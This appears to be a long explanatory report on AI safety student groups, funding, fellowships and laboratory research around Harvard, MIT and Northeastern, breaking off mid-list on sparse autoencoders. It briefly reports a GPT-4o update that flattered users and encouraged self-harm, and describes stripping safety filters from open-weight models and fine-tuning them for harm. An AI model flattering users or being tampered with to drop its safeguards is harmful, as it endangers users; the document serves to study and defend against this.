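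MAIA runs a single eight-week course, AI Safety Fundamentals, and sends people who are particularly interested in policy to AISST. The course covers the direction of AI development, evidence of misalignment, how it could cause harm, technical remedies, policy and careers. During term, about ten people meet with two facilitators over dinner in MAIA's office. In summer, groups of about six meet online with one facilitator. According to MAIA's *Get Involved*, anyone may apply and no background is needed, though MIT students get preference. The latest round began the week of 28 September 2026.

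Applicants for MAIA membership must have taken the course or have equivalent experience. They fill in a form that takes about an hour, and MAIA's executive board decides case by case. Members must live in the Boston area but don't have to study at MIT. They have access to the office at any hour and to computing resources for research, and they meet visiting researchers in small groups. Recent visitors include Nate Soares of MIRI and Josh Clymer of OpenAI.

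The groups have clearly grown, but their membership counts from different years cannot be used to calculate how fast.

| Date | Group | Count | People included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | HAIST | 15 or more | Active members, admitted because they were considering careers in alignment |
| March 2023 | HAIST | 35 | Harvard and MIT students, excluding about 50 on the introductory course |
| March 2024 | AISST | About 60 | Undergraduate and graduate students who did research or joined reading groups |
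| 2026 | MAIA | 300 or more | "Active members", including people from outside MIT |

The last count comes from MAIA, which does not define "active". Its Slack messaging workspace has more than 1,300 people in it, but someone can stay there for years without taking part. The list of people who run MAIA gives a better idea of the committed core. It names seven board members and nine other organisers, not many more than the dozen or so who ran both groups in 2022.

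MAIA also counts 43 papers by members and alumni. The total includes work that people did after leaving, and MAIA doesn't specify how many years it covers. AISST's count of more than 24 papers and policy works from summer 2024 covers a shorter period but a broad range of subjects. Three of the papers in its summary, all by a postdoctoral researcher who belonged to the group, are about medical scans.

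Undergraduates contributed substantially to some of the work. Oam Patel, then a Harvard student, took part in a study that found that a chatbot keeps an internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status. When the researchers changed this estimate to low social status and left the conversation the same, the chatbot recommended cheap flights more often. Another student, Carson Ezell, was a first author of a paper arguing that outside auditors cannot judge a model's safety properly if they can only send it questions and read the answers.

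### What Harvard undergraduates think about the risk

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, April 2024) gives some idea of how many students shared the groups' concerns. Harvard's undergraduate association commissioned the survey, and two of its four authors, Wu and Nikola Jurković, were the director and deputy director of AISST. The researchers invited all undergraduates through mailing lists, offered gift cards to 100 random respondents, and received 326 responses. To check that respondents were reading carefully, they included a question about alien abduction and stated which answer to choose. They discarded the responses of 53 people who chose another answer, which left 273.

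About 40% of these students agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The full sentence, which the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, places that risk beside other dangers to society, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The survey's abstract describes these students as wanting the risk treated with "the same urgency" as those two dangers. That goes further than the sentence does, since a student could agree with it while ranking AI well below nuclear war.

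The sample matched the student body in gender and class year, but computer science students and Asian students were overrepresented. According to the paper, this made little difference. But it could well have raised the 40%, because respondents who had taken an AI class were more likely to agree, and people already interested in AI were more likely to open the survey. Harvard College has roughly 7,000 students, so fewer than one in twenty answered.

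Students' answers to an open question about their biggest concerns suggest that extinction was rarely the first thing on their minds. The answers were sorted into 134 entries, of which 44 were about job loss and nine about extinction. Overreliance on AI, misinformation, deliberate misuse and inequality also came up more often than extinction. Many students evidently agreed with the groups' central claim when they read it, but far fewer would have raised it themselves.

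About 55% of respondents wanted more classes on how generative AI would affect the future. Wu had told Harvard Magazine a month earlier that Harvard had no classes on AI safety "in the way that we think of it", and the student group's courses partly filled that gap. In spring 2025 AISST also ran a series of events with the Berkman Klein Center, the university's internet research centre, according to the center's *Student Leaders In AI*. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught Harvard's own AI safety course that autumn. The course's conflict-of-interest notice quotes him as hoping that its graduates will work in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors (Harvard, 2025).

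The evidence about opinion at MIT is more anecdotal. *Questioning Dangerous Technologies at MIT* (Marx, 2026) describes two meetings there. At a symposium around 2023, hardly any of 100 students and researchers raised a hand when asked about their concerns. In September 2026, a doctoral student asked a room of about 50 students who was scared about AI safety, and all of them raised a hand. The second meeting was the autumn opening of MIT Radius, an ethics programme that encourages criticism of technology, so it probably attracted people who were already worried.

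Many students active in Radius also work with MAIA. In 2026 they supported proposed AI regulation in Massachusetts and joined a national student walkout against the development of frontier AI. In 2022, the student groups mainly prepared people for research and policy careers, and students have more recently begun applying what the groups teach to political protest.

### Objections to the groups

HAIST's founders acknowledged that some members might help deploy dangerous systems. Students who learn machine learning to make AI safe can use the same skills to make it more powerful. The founders tried to reduce this risk by offering engineering training only to people who had completed an introductory alignment course or already knew as much.

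An organiser later said that AI programmes attract many people who are excited by the technology and care little about safety. He explained that the first weeks dealt with safety so that these people might lose interest and leave before the technical lessons began. He added that most of the course's technical material would not help anyone build more capable systems.

The plan to teach interpretability earlier might keep more people in the course, but some of them would be people the opening weeks were supposed to filter out. The groups have never had a reliable way to identify those students, and a test of motivation would be easy to fake. The groups have also helped people find work at frontier labs, which do safety research while developing stronger models. People who think these labs are making the danger worse will see some of those placements as failures.

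Other critics object to where the recruits come from. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) described wealthy donors recruiting "an army of elite college students" to fight a hypothetical danger. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's work on AI ethics, and others argued that the focus on this danger drew attention away from existing harms, such as biased mortgage algorithms. Paul Edwards, who taught a course on human extinction at Stanford, worried that members of the movement reviewed one another's work on online forums and cut out academic experts.

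Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that algorithmic racism also deserved a strong response. He said that it shared a cause with the more speculative risks, since both involve AI systems behaving in ways their programmers did not intend, and that the speculative risks had received too little attention from others. The work of AISST's members gives his argument some support. Patel, for example, studied how chatbots treat users of different social status, a question that Gebru's side might also have raised. Edwards's complaint also applies less to these groups than it might to others, because many of their members are doctoral students who publish at academic conferences.

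The charge of elitism is harder to answer, because organisers saw selective universities as an advantage. Daniela Shuman of Harvard's effective altruism group told the Crimson that Harvard and MIT had already done most of the vetting for ambitious people. HAIST and MAIA then recruited through friends, which tends to bring in more people like the existing members. Another leader of the effective altruism group thought word of mouth might help explain why its applicants were mostly men.

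MAIA has since opened membership to independent researchers and to students from other universities. *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, a July 2026 appeal from the wider movement, seeks founders for groups at colleges such as Howard, Wellesley and Michigan State, and cites Boston University's group as a strong one from outside the most prestigious universities. A Harvard freshman may get a message about the field from a friend, but students at colleges without a group still have to find it on their own.

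A third worry is that both groups depend on one funder. Coefficient Giving, which funds MAIA, also paid organisers, including Davies, when it was called Open Philanthropy. A single donor can influence which risks students hear about without giving instructions, because organisers know what kind of group is likely to get a grant. It can also withdraw its support. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant for an effective altruism office in Harvard Square, then put it under review after the recipient had signed a lease.

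The organisers' replies dealt mainly with how they spent the money. Levin argued that AI safety was much shorter of people than of money, so it made sense to spend money on finding people. Davies said he regarded his grant as an hourly wage, since he had given up other jobs to build HAIST. These are fair answers to a charge of extravagance, but the groups still depend on the funding. If it stopped, students could probably keep a weekly reading group going, because HAIST had begun with little more than a room, dinner and some printed papers. They would find it much harder to keep an office open day and night or to pay organisers enough to replace another job.

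## The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative: money, offices and fellowships

By the end of 2022, HAIST and MAIA depended on more than a dozen part-time organisers. That winter, four of the people behind the groups founded a nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), to give the groups paid help. The founders included Xander Davies, who had co-founded HAIST, and Trevor Levin, who had helped run its retreats. CBAI mainly supported the student groups in its first years, and began running its own research fellowships in 2025.

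### Why the student groups needed a nonprofit

CBAI's founders believed that undergraduates and graduate students could quickly start doing valuable work on the risks of advanced AI. When they announced CBAI, they said the area still lacked office space, advanced programmes, research, community events, internships and jobs. Their first vacancies were for generalists to run activities for students, such as a co-director, a programme lead and an operations associate, rather than for researchers.

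A nonprofit could also hold grants and sign leases, which is difficult for a student club. Before CBAI existed, the grant for HAIST's first office went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that promotes the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 to rent and refurbish a temporary space for one year. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* dates the grant to August 2022. CBAI later took over this role as fiscal sponsor of both groups. Grantable's *Summer Research Fellowship* lists the sponsorship among CBAI's activities, along with technical bootcamps.

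### Offices, bootcamps and weekends in Essex

Offices were among CBAI's first large expenses. Open Philanthropy recommended $151,678 to lease space for HAIST and $143,751 to rent an office for MAIA, whose organisers had partly blamed its high dropout on not having one. CBAI's fellows now share workspace with members of the student groups, so undergraduates can easily meet people doing full-time research.

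CBAI's first teaching project was a machine-learning bootcamp in the winter of 2022–23. It used the curriculum of MLAB, an intensive programming course that Redwood Research developed for people who wanted to work on alignment. Students could learn in the reading groups why a language model might behave badly, but to test those explanations they had to know how to build, train and examine a model.

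Some of this teaching took place in California. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants, together worth $284,629, for bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge and a student research programme at Harvard and MIT. Another of its grants, worth $42,807, paid for a cybersecurity bootcamp lasting several weeks.

The retreats of 2022 have become a regular series. The Harvard-MIT AI Safety Workshops take place five times per academic year in Essex, on the coast north of Boston, according to *Workshops and Events Lead*, a 2026 job advertisement from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). Each has about 40 participants and 10 guests, which makes about 200 participant places a year, though a keen student may well take more than one. CBAI chooses the participants together with AISST and MAIA, and the programme includes talks, discussions and career advice.

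CBAI's invitation list includes Redwood Research, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI's safety teams and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. All five are headquartered outside Massachusetts. The list also includes academics from the Cambridge area, but a student who asks guests about jobs that weekend will mostly hear about jobs elsewhere. CBAI's monthly networking event in Cambridge is better suited to introducing people who already live there.

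Organisers of university AI groups have had their own workshops, each lasting several days. Open Philanthropy recommended $38,220 for the first, $66,950 for another and $78,000 for a third.

### What the grants paid for

Open Philanthropy's published grants to CBAI from 2023 to 2025 total at least $3.88 million, as the table shows. The largest grants were for the student groups. The biggest, $1,170,000 in October 2024, paid the running costs of both groups, according to *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, an entry in the grant database of Good Ventures, a foundation that Open Philanthropy advised. Another entry with the same title lists $612,470 for MAIA's running costs and office. Open Philanthropy also gave $550,000 for work with Harvard students and $387,741 for outreach and education at both universities.

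| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Probably early 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including both student groups |
| Probably 2023 | $284,629 | Bootcamps and a student research programme (two grants) |
| Probably March 2023 | $151,678 | HAIST's office |
| Probably 2023 | $143,751 | MAIA's office |
| 2023 | $38,220 | Workshop for university organisers |
| 2023, after March | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students |
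| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's running costs and office |
| Probably late 2023 | $66,950 | Workshop for university organisers |
| 2024 | $78,000 | Workshop for university organisers |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Running costs of AISST and MAIA |
| Probably 2024 | $42,807 | Cybersecurity bootcamp |
| 2025 | $350,000 | Summer research fellowship |
| Total | $3,876,246 | |

The dates marked "probably" are inferences from tax filings and from remarks in which the funder mentions its earlier support.

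Four grants for the student groups' teaching, outreach and running costs come to $2.72 million, or 70% of the total. Bootcamps and separate office leases account for about 8% each, and the organisers' workshops for 5%. The remaining 9% paid for the 2025 research fellowship. No grant in the table was for a permanent research post.

Some of the teaching money also supported research. MAIA's members do research in the office that the grants pay for, and the two bootcamp grants included a student research programme. CBAI's funders reported $146,200 for an "AI alignment research program" in 2023. Adding this sum to the fellowship money would raise the share for research to about 13%, all of which would still go to people in training.

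Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, a digest of tax filings, lists three funders for 2023 and 2024: the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and the Good Ventures Foundation. All three were probably paying out grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's $1,849,420 for 2024 is exactly the sum of three grants in the table ($1,170,000, $612,470 and $66,950), and its $550,000 for 2023 matches a fourth.

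The three funders' payments add up to $3,527,084. The grants in the table, excluding the 2025 fellowship, add up to $3,526,246, which is $838 less. The match must be partly luck, because some individual entries differ a lot. For example, the filings show $180,000 for a cybersecurity bootcamp in 2024, more than four times the grant in the table. The table may also omit other grants.

CBAI had revenue of $2.0 million in 2024, 31% more than the year before, according to Grantable. That implies about $3.5 million over the two years, so nearly all of CBAI's income seems to have come through Open Philanthropy. CBAI therefore depends on the same funder as the student groups it sponsors, and gives them little protection if that funder withdraws its support.

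CBAI spent $1.1 million in 2024 and ended the year with $1.4 million in assets, enough for about 15 months at the same rate. Much of that money presumably came from the October grant, which was already promised to the student groups.

These are modest sums by the funder's standards. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* records $7,644,020, nearly twice the table's total, for a Harvard Square office. The office was to house about 50 professionals, and CBAI would not have run it.

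### The turn to research fellowships

In 2025 CBAI started paying people to do research full-time. Good Ventures describes the $350,000 grant for that summer as support for fellows who would work closely with established researchers and produce "meaningful research outputs". A student could now go from a reading group and a weekend in Essex to a research project within the same small network.

The spring 2026 programme ran from 2 February to 10 April, with 15 places and an $8,000 stipend. The summer programme had 30 places, according to AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*, and Opportunities for Youth's *Apply Now* (2026) gives its dates as 8 June to 10 August. Summer fellows received $10,000 for nine weeks, or about $1,110 a week, up from $800 in spring. In both programmes, CBAI offered housing, meals and up to $10,000 of computing per fellow.

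Stipends and full computing budgets for 30 people come to $600,000, excluding housing and food. The entire grant for the first summer was $350,000. CBAI must have found more money for 2026 or expected most fellows to use much less computing than they were allowed.

Undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and recent graduates could apply for the summer fellowship. CBAI does not sponsor visas, so foreigners already needed permission to work in the United States, usually through the schemes that let foreign students take jobs related to their degrees. This ruled out most people living abroad. Some of them might have been the strongest applicants, but they would also have found it hardest to stay in Boston afterwards.

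The fellowships left little time between the application deadline and the first day. Ogar (2026), in *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)*, gives a deadline of 12 April, eight weeks before the start. Spring applicants had only seven weeks, which must have been awkward for anyone who had to arrange leave from a degree or a job.

### How a project runs

Prospective fellows start by choosing a mentor. According to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), each mentor in the spring 2026 round published a list of projects and the qualifications they required. Applicants filled in a general form and, for some mentors, also answered a question, did a trial task or passed a coding test. CBAI then interviewed them for 15 minutes, and the mentor interviewed them separately. A good applicant could presumably be rejected because the mentor they wanted had no room.

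Mentors came from institutions including Harvard, MIT, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Washington think tanks. They gave each fellow one or two hours a week, or 10 to 20 hours over the whole programme. Fellows whose mentors worked in the Cambridge area had to spend at least one day a week in the mentor's laboratory. Fellows whose mentors were in London or Washington would have most of their daily contact with other fellows and CBAI staff.

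CBAI employs research managers, including one for technical projects and one for governance in the spring 2026 programme. They read drafts, help fellows plan, and put them in touch with people who can solve particular problems. A mentor may know the subject much better, but a manager in the same office can notice that a fellow has spent a week of a ten-week project on an experiment that will not work.

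For example, a fellow might want to test whether a language model withholds information it has learned. In the first weeks, the fellow and mentor would choose one model and one kind of question, keeping the project small enough to finish by April. The fellow could then spend the computing budget on renting graphics processors, the chips that run such models, or on access to a company's model. The results might become a paper, a blog post or a working demonstration. If the experiment raised a question that needed more time, the fellow could apply for an extension.

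The summer 2026 subjects were broad. Besides alignment and interpretability they included:

- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement;
- multi-agent safety, the study of what can go wrong when several AI systems deal with one another;
- technical governance, such as tests of models' abilities, safety standards, and ways to track or limit the computing power that goes into training;
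- the economics of AI capable of transforming society.

This range suits a city with several universities, since an economist or a mathematician can take part without first specialising in neural networks. It also makes the programme's results harder to compare, because a governance fellow may write for officials and never submit a conference paper.

### Papers, and what they prove

CBAI's clearest evidence of success is the work of its first cohort of fellows. In its 2026 job advertisements, CBAI lists papers accepted at ICLR and a spotlight paper, one the organisers pick out for special attention, at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS. ICLR and NeurIPS are two of the main machine learning conferences. Other fellows presented reports to policymakers in Washington, started a research group, or found jobs in the field.

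The advertisement for the spring fellowship had stated more grandly that fellows had "been accepted into NeurIPS and ICLR". The later wording is more exact. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with its own reviewers, and usually takes papers at an earlier stage than the main conference does. A spotlight at a workshop is still a good result for somebody who may have been new to the subject a few months before.

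None of these statements gives a number of papers or a share of the fellows. CBAI could truthfully say that "some" fellows got research jobs whether 3 or 12 people from a cohort of 15 did. The extension rate of about 50% is more precise, but it isn't an independent check on the fellows' work. CBAI decides who gets an extension, so the rate reflects its confidence in the fellows and the money it had available.

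Even exact numbers would not show how much the fellowship helped. CBAI picks people who have passed up to four stages of selection, and some were presumably doing research already. Many would have published papers or found jobs anyway. A reasonable comparison would be with applicants who reached the mentor interview but narrowly missed a place. If the fellows had done much better than this group a year later, the programme would deserve a good part of the credit. CBAI could make this comparison with little effort, since it already has the rejected applicants' names and applications, but groups of 15 or 30 would leave a wide margin of error.

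In spring 2026 the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) was still advertising for a research program associate whose duties would include designing a way to judge its programmes across cohorts. The associate was to start in May, after the first summer cohort and the spring cohort had finished. The advertisement describes success as fellows publishing papers, getting positions at top research groups or having a "transformative research experience". A position in London would meet this definition as well as one in Cambridge, so CBAI has no particular reason to count how many fellows stay in the area.

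### The expansion of 2026

CBAI planned to hold fellowships in autumn, spring and summer, double its cohort size and quadruple its team during 2026. It also wanted to increase the Essex workshops from five to eight per academic year, which would bring the number of places to about 320. It hoped to work with university research groups to add weekend workshops on specialised subjects.

Of CBAI's plans, the larger cohort has progressed furthest. CBAI advertised 30 summer places, twice the spring maximum, as planned, but they may not all have been filled. The two programmes together offered 420 weeks of research, equivalent to about eight people working for a year. It is too early to judge the increase in workshops, because the 2026–27 academic year has months left.

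It is unclear how large the staff became. CBAI promised in its job advertisements to quadruple its team but never gave the starting number. A company profile on a job site, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, lists 17 employees, but it also gives the founding year as 1974, so its staff figure deserves little trust. CBAI advertised for research managers, an events lead, a program associate and part-time help with operations. It offered anybody $5,000 for suggesting a person it went on to hire, and a $100 gift card for suggesting a successful fellow. Perhaps CBAI found experienced managers much scarcer than people who wanted to be fellows.

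The most ambitious addition was a fellowship on AI and biosecurity, the prevention of harm from dangerous organisms. AI models might help someone design a biological weapon, but they might also help scientists detect an outbreak or develop a vaccine. Boston suits such a programme because it has biologists at its universities and biotechnology companies around Kendall Square. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's advertisement *Program Lead, AIxBio* sought a founding organiser to recruit mentors, oversee research managers and set the programme's direction. A second advertisement, *Research Manager, AIxBio (Part-time)*, invited postdocs and other researchers to do the work alongside their existing jobs.

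These advertisements show that CBAI was serious enough about the programme to hire for it, but not that a first cohort took place. The fellowship still needed a founder and mentors, so it could easily have been delayed into 2027.

If the vacancies were filled, the expansion added some lasting AI safety jobs to Cambridge. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety* role pays $100,000 to $145,000 a year and is 70% research management and 30% programme management. A manager needs to understand interpretability or governance well enough to criticise a fellow's work, so the job could suit a researcher who wants to stay in Boston, but they would spend most of their time on other people's projects. The fellows earn the equivalent of about $58,000 a year at the summer rate, plus housing, and their pay stops after nine weeks unless they get an extension.

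## AI safety research in university laboratories

A doctoral student in a university laboratory can spend five years on a question that a CBAI fellow would have nine or ten weeks to study. Some of CBAI's mentors come from these laboratories. Three local groups have a sustained record in alignment or interpretability: Dylan Hadfield-Menell's and Max Tegmark's at MIT, and David Bau's at Northeastern. Some researchers at Harvard and at MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics and technology of computing, also work on AI safety.

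### Testing what an AI system values

Hadfield-Menell, who leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group, wants AI systems to serve both their users and society. Since at least 2022, the group has studied recommendation systems, a simple example of AI systems that can fail both.

Suppose a video site can recommend either a lecture or a celebrity quarrel. A viewer would watch the lecture for 20 minutes and rate it 8 out of 10 the next day, but would watch the quarrel for 40 minutes and rate it 3. The site records minutes but not ratings, so its engineers program it to maximise minutes, and it recommends the quarrel. More viewing records would only reinforce this choice. The engineers could start asking viewers for ratings, but the system would then be optimised only for viewers. If the quarrel rested on a false rumour, viewers might rate it 9 even though it harmed the rumour's victim.

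Researchers must identify a system's values before they can correct them. A common method is to give a language model questions from opinion polls and see which country's answers are closest to its own. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the results are reliable in *Randomness, Not Representation*.

The researchers gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. Each question had four possible answers. The researchers changed only the format, either reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and a change of format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Reversing the order of the answers could therefore make a model's opinions seem to match those of a different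 country.

A second experiment looked for values in decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. This produced 600 pairs, 100 for each of six cultural dimensions, and the models then rated the letters. The researchers varied four things:

- whether a model compared the two letters or scored each one separately;
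- whether it had to give reasons first;
- how many points the rating scale had;
- whether it played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

Of the 24 combinations of a change and a cultural dimension, 14 produced a statistically significant shift. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, 0.77 on the study's scale, on preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks, but an effect of only 0.015 where the letters differed in their attitude to hierarchy. The models' preferences were less random than the paper's title suggests, but an evaluator who tried only one format could not tell which preferences were stable.

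The researchers also told the models to answer as people from particular countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that software had optimised with sample answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. Averaging may explain part of the remaining gap. If each country's answer is an average over many people, it will tend to lie near the middle of the scale, while a model has to pick one option.

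The last experiment re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues, who had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking of 11 countries when GPT-4o had to favor one country in each pair. When they added "no preference" to the possible answers, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

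The model may still have a slight bias if it rates all lives as equal but breaks every tie in the same direction. But Mazeika's group had described the biases as deeply ingrained, and that claim is hard to defend if adding one option removes them. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans before running such tests, so that they cannot pick the format with the most striking result. Newer models may also be more consistent than these five, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

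### Protecting models that anyone can download

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could do this because GPT-4o ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. It could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because anyone can download and keep that model's weights, which are the connection strengths it acquired in training.

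*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 unsolved problems that follow from this difference. Anyone who downloads a model can delete the filters that block dangerous requests and fine-tune the model (train it further) on harmful examples. Nobody else can monitor what they do with it. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves and survive attempts to remove it.

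One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In an earlier project, O'Brien and others filtered out texts related to biological threats, using less than 1% of the computing power that training required. The filter also discarded many harmless documents. The resulting model knew much less about biological threats, but it could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Filtering also seems to work less well for tendencies such as toxic language than for whole fields of science.

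Another approach is to train a model to forget what it knows or to resist later fine-tuning. Inventors of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones fail after several hundred training steps. A step can include several examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the defences clearly do worse in outside tests. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps.

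Casper and colleagues do not expect any of these methods to be enough alone. They argue for combining them, releasing models in stages, and developing ways to trace modified copies. They also want developers to report more. Developers gave some account of filtering data for safety for six of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Only gpt-oss was released with tests of what happens when somebody fine-tunes it for harm. None of the developers mentioned training against tampering, staged release or methods for tracing copies. Some may have used these methods without saying so, which would leave outsiders unable to judge them.

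This subject suits a university laboratory because academics can study downloadable models without a company's permission, and companies have limited incentives to do the work. But the work does not require many people in one place. Four of the paper's 22 authors give an MIT affiliation, and the others come from institutions including Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

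### Causal tracing, a method from 2022

Bau's group tries to find out which parts of a model produce a particular answer. An influential early example is causal tracing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by today's standards. Kevin Meng was one of the undergraduates whose research Bau supervised.

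A language model divides a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. There are hundreds of these states even for a short sentence, and the researchers wanted to know which ones mattered when the model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They proceeded as follows:

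1. They ran the model normally, saved every hidden state, and recorded the probability it gave to "Seattle".
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model now had little idea which building the sentence was about, so the probability of "Seattle" fell.
3. They repeated the noisy run, but at one token and one layer they replaced the hidden state with the one saved from the normal run. The model then continued without further interference, and they measured the probability again.
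4. They did this for every token and layer in turn, which gave them a map of the states that could rescue the answer.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 60% in the normal run, 10% in the noisy run and 35% after the researchers restore one state. The total effect of the noise is 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points. The indirect effect of the restored state is 35 − 10 = 25 points, so restoring that state alone recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

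Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring the most effective single state in the middle of the model, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. That state was at the last token of the subject's name, such as the end of "Needle". The researchers had expected strong effects at the end of the sentence, just before the answer, but had not known about this earlier site.

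Meng and colleagues then restored the two main parts of each layer separately: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. Restoring the feed-forward part at the end of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has read the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

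Causal tracing cannot prove where a model stores a fact, because an internal state that restores the right answer may only be passing on a fact stored elsewhere. The researchers therefore tried to change facts directly, using a method called ROME. It alters the weights of one middle layer so that the model associates the Space Needle with Paris, for example, and disturbs other associations as little as possible. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved 99.6%, so the result is weak evidence of where models store facts. A harder set of false statements provided better evidence. ROME's changes carried over to reworded questions without spreading to other subjects, while the rival methods achieved only one or the other.

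Editing facts in a model has since proved more complicated. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France and adjust its other answers to match. Casper and colleagues list these ripple effects among the unsolved problems of editing, along with edits that fail to carry over to new contexts.

The group has since applied similar methods to questions closer to safety. In a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Bau and others reported that language models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. If so, a monitor might be able to detect that a model represents a request as harmful even when the model complies.

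### Experiments inside a shared model

Few academics can carry out causal tracing on the largest models. Just loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory on specialised processors. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveys which models researchers studied in 184 interpretability papers. In 60.6% of those published since February 2023, the largest model studied scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, even though much better models were already available to download. Interpretability results may therefore not apply to the systems that people worry about.

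The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is Northeastern's attempt to close this gap. The National Science Foundation gave the university $9 million for it, more than twice the total of Open Philanthropy's published grants to CBAI.

A researcher who uses NDIF writes an experiment on a laptop with a free software library called NNsight. Before running anything, the library records the experiment as a graph that specifies which values to read from inside the model, what to calculate from them, and where to insert the results. The laptop sends this graph to NDIF's servers, where the model is already in memory. The servers run the model, carry out the researcher's steps as it runs, and send back only the values the researcher asked to keep.

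In one demonstration, the developers gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model the words "The truth is the" and set three units in one of its middle layers to a high value. This made the model produce the opposite of its usual answer, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention took three lines of code. A user could do causal tracing in much the same way, by saving the hidden states from a normal run and inserting them one at a time into a noisy run.

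Many researchers can share one copy of a model because each experiment changes only a temporary calculation and leaves the weights unchanged. Sharing also saves researchers from loading the model on their own machines, which takes longer for larger models. In tests, NDIF was faster for models with at least three billion parameters.

The service is for open-weight models only. Companies could technically offer the same access to closed models such as Claude without revealing the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage this, but also warn that people could use such access to find weaknesses in a model.

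NDIF now offers free remote access for research. Several of its developers helped write a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, which appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2025. Bau used NDIF's tools to start ARBOR, an open project on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. More than 30 people had joined when Northeastern University published *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models*. They discussed topics such as deceptive behaviour and how a model detects a mistake and backtracks. Bau argued that laboratories waste effort when each examines the same basic features of every new model, and that they should do this groundwork together in public.

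NDIF's contribution to science is harder to judge. Bau's group had seven papers accepted at conferences in 2026, on subjects including how language models keep track of beliefs, but he and his students might have done some of this work without the service. In *NAIRR at 2 years*, a review of a federal programme that gives researchers computing resources, NSF still wrote that NDIF "will provide" insights. The best measure would be the number of papers by outsiders who had no other way to study a large model. NDIF asks users to report their publications, so it should eventually be able to count them.

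NDIF supports graduate students and engineers at Northeastern University, but it gives other researchers one less reason to move there. Its main computers are at the University of Illinois, and Northeastern's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* said people would be able to run experiments from their laptops. A student in Texas can therefore use it as easily as one in Boston.

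### A test of sparse autoencoders

Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, leads a research group at MIT that also studies how language models work internally. In 2025 members of the group tested the sparse autoencoder, one of the most popular tools in interpretability. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller neural network that converts a language model's internal activity into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally each number stands for one concept that a person can understand, such as Italy or bad grammar.

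Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers cannot check the translation directly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether it helped with a practical task called probing. A probe is a simple program that learns to read some fact from a model's internal activity, such as whether a sentence mentions a living room. If sparse autoencoders find the right concepts, probes that use them should learn from fewer or poorer examples.

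The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and mainly used Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. They tried ordinary conditions and four difficult ones:

- very few training examples;
- many more examples of one answer than of the other;
- wrong labels on some examples;
- test examples that differed from the training examples, such as sentences in another language.

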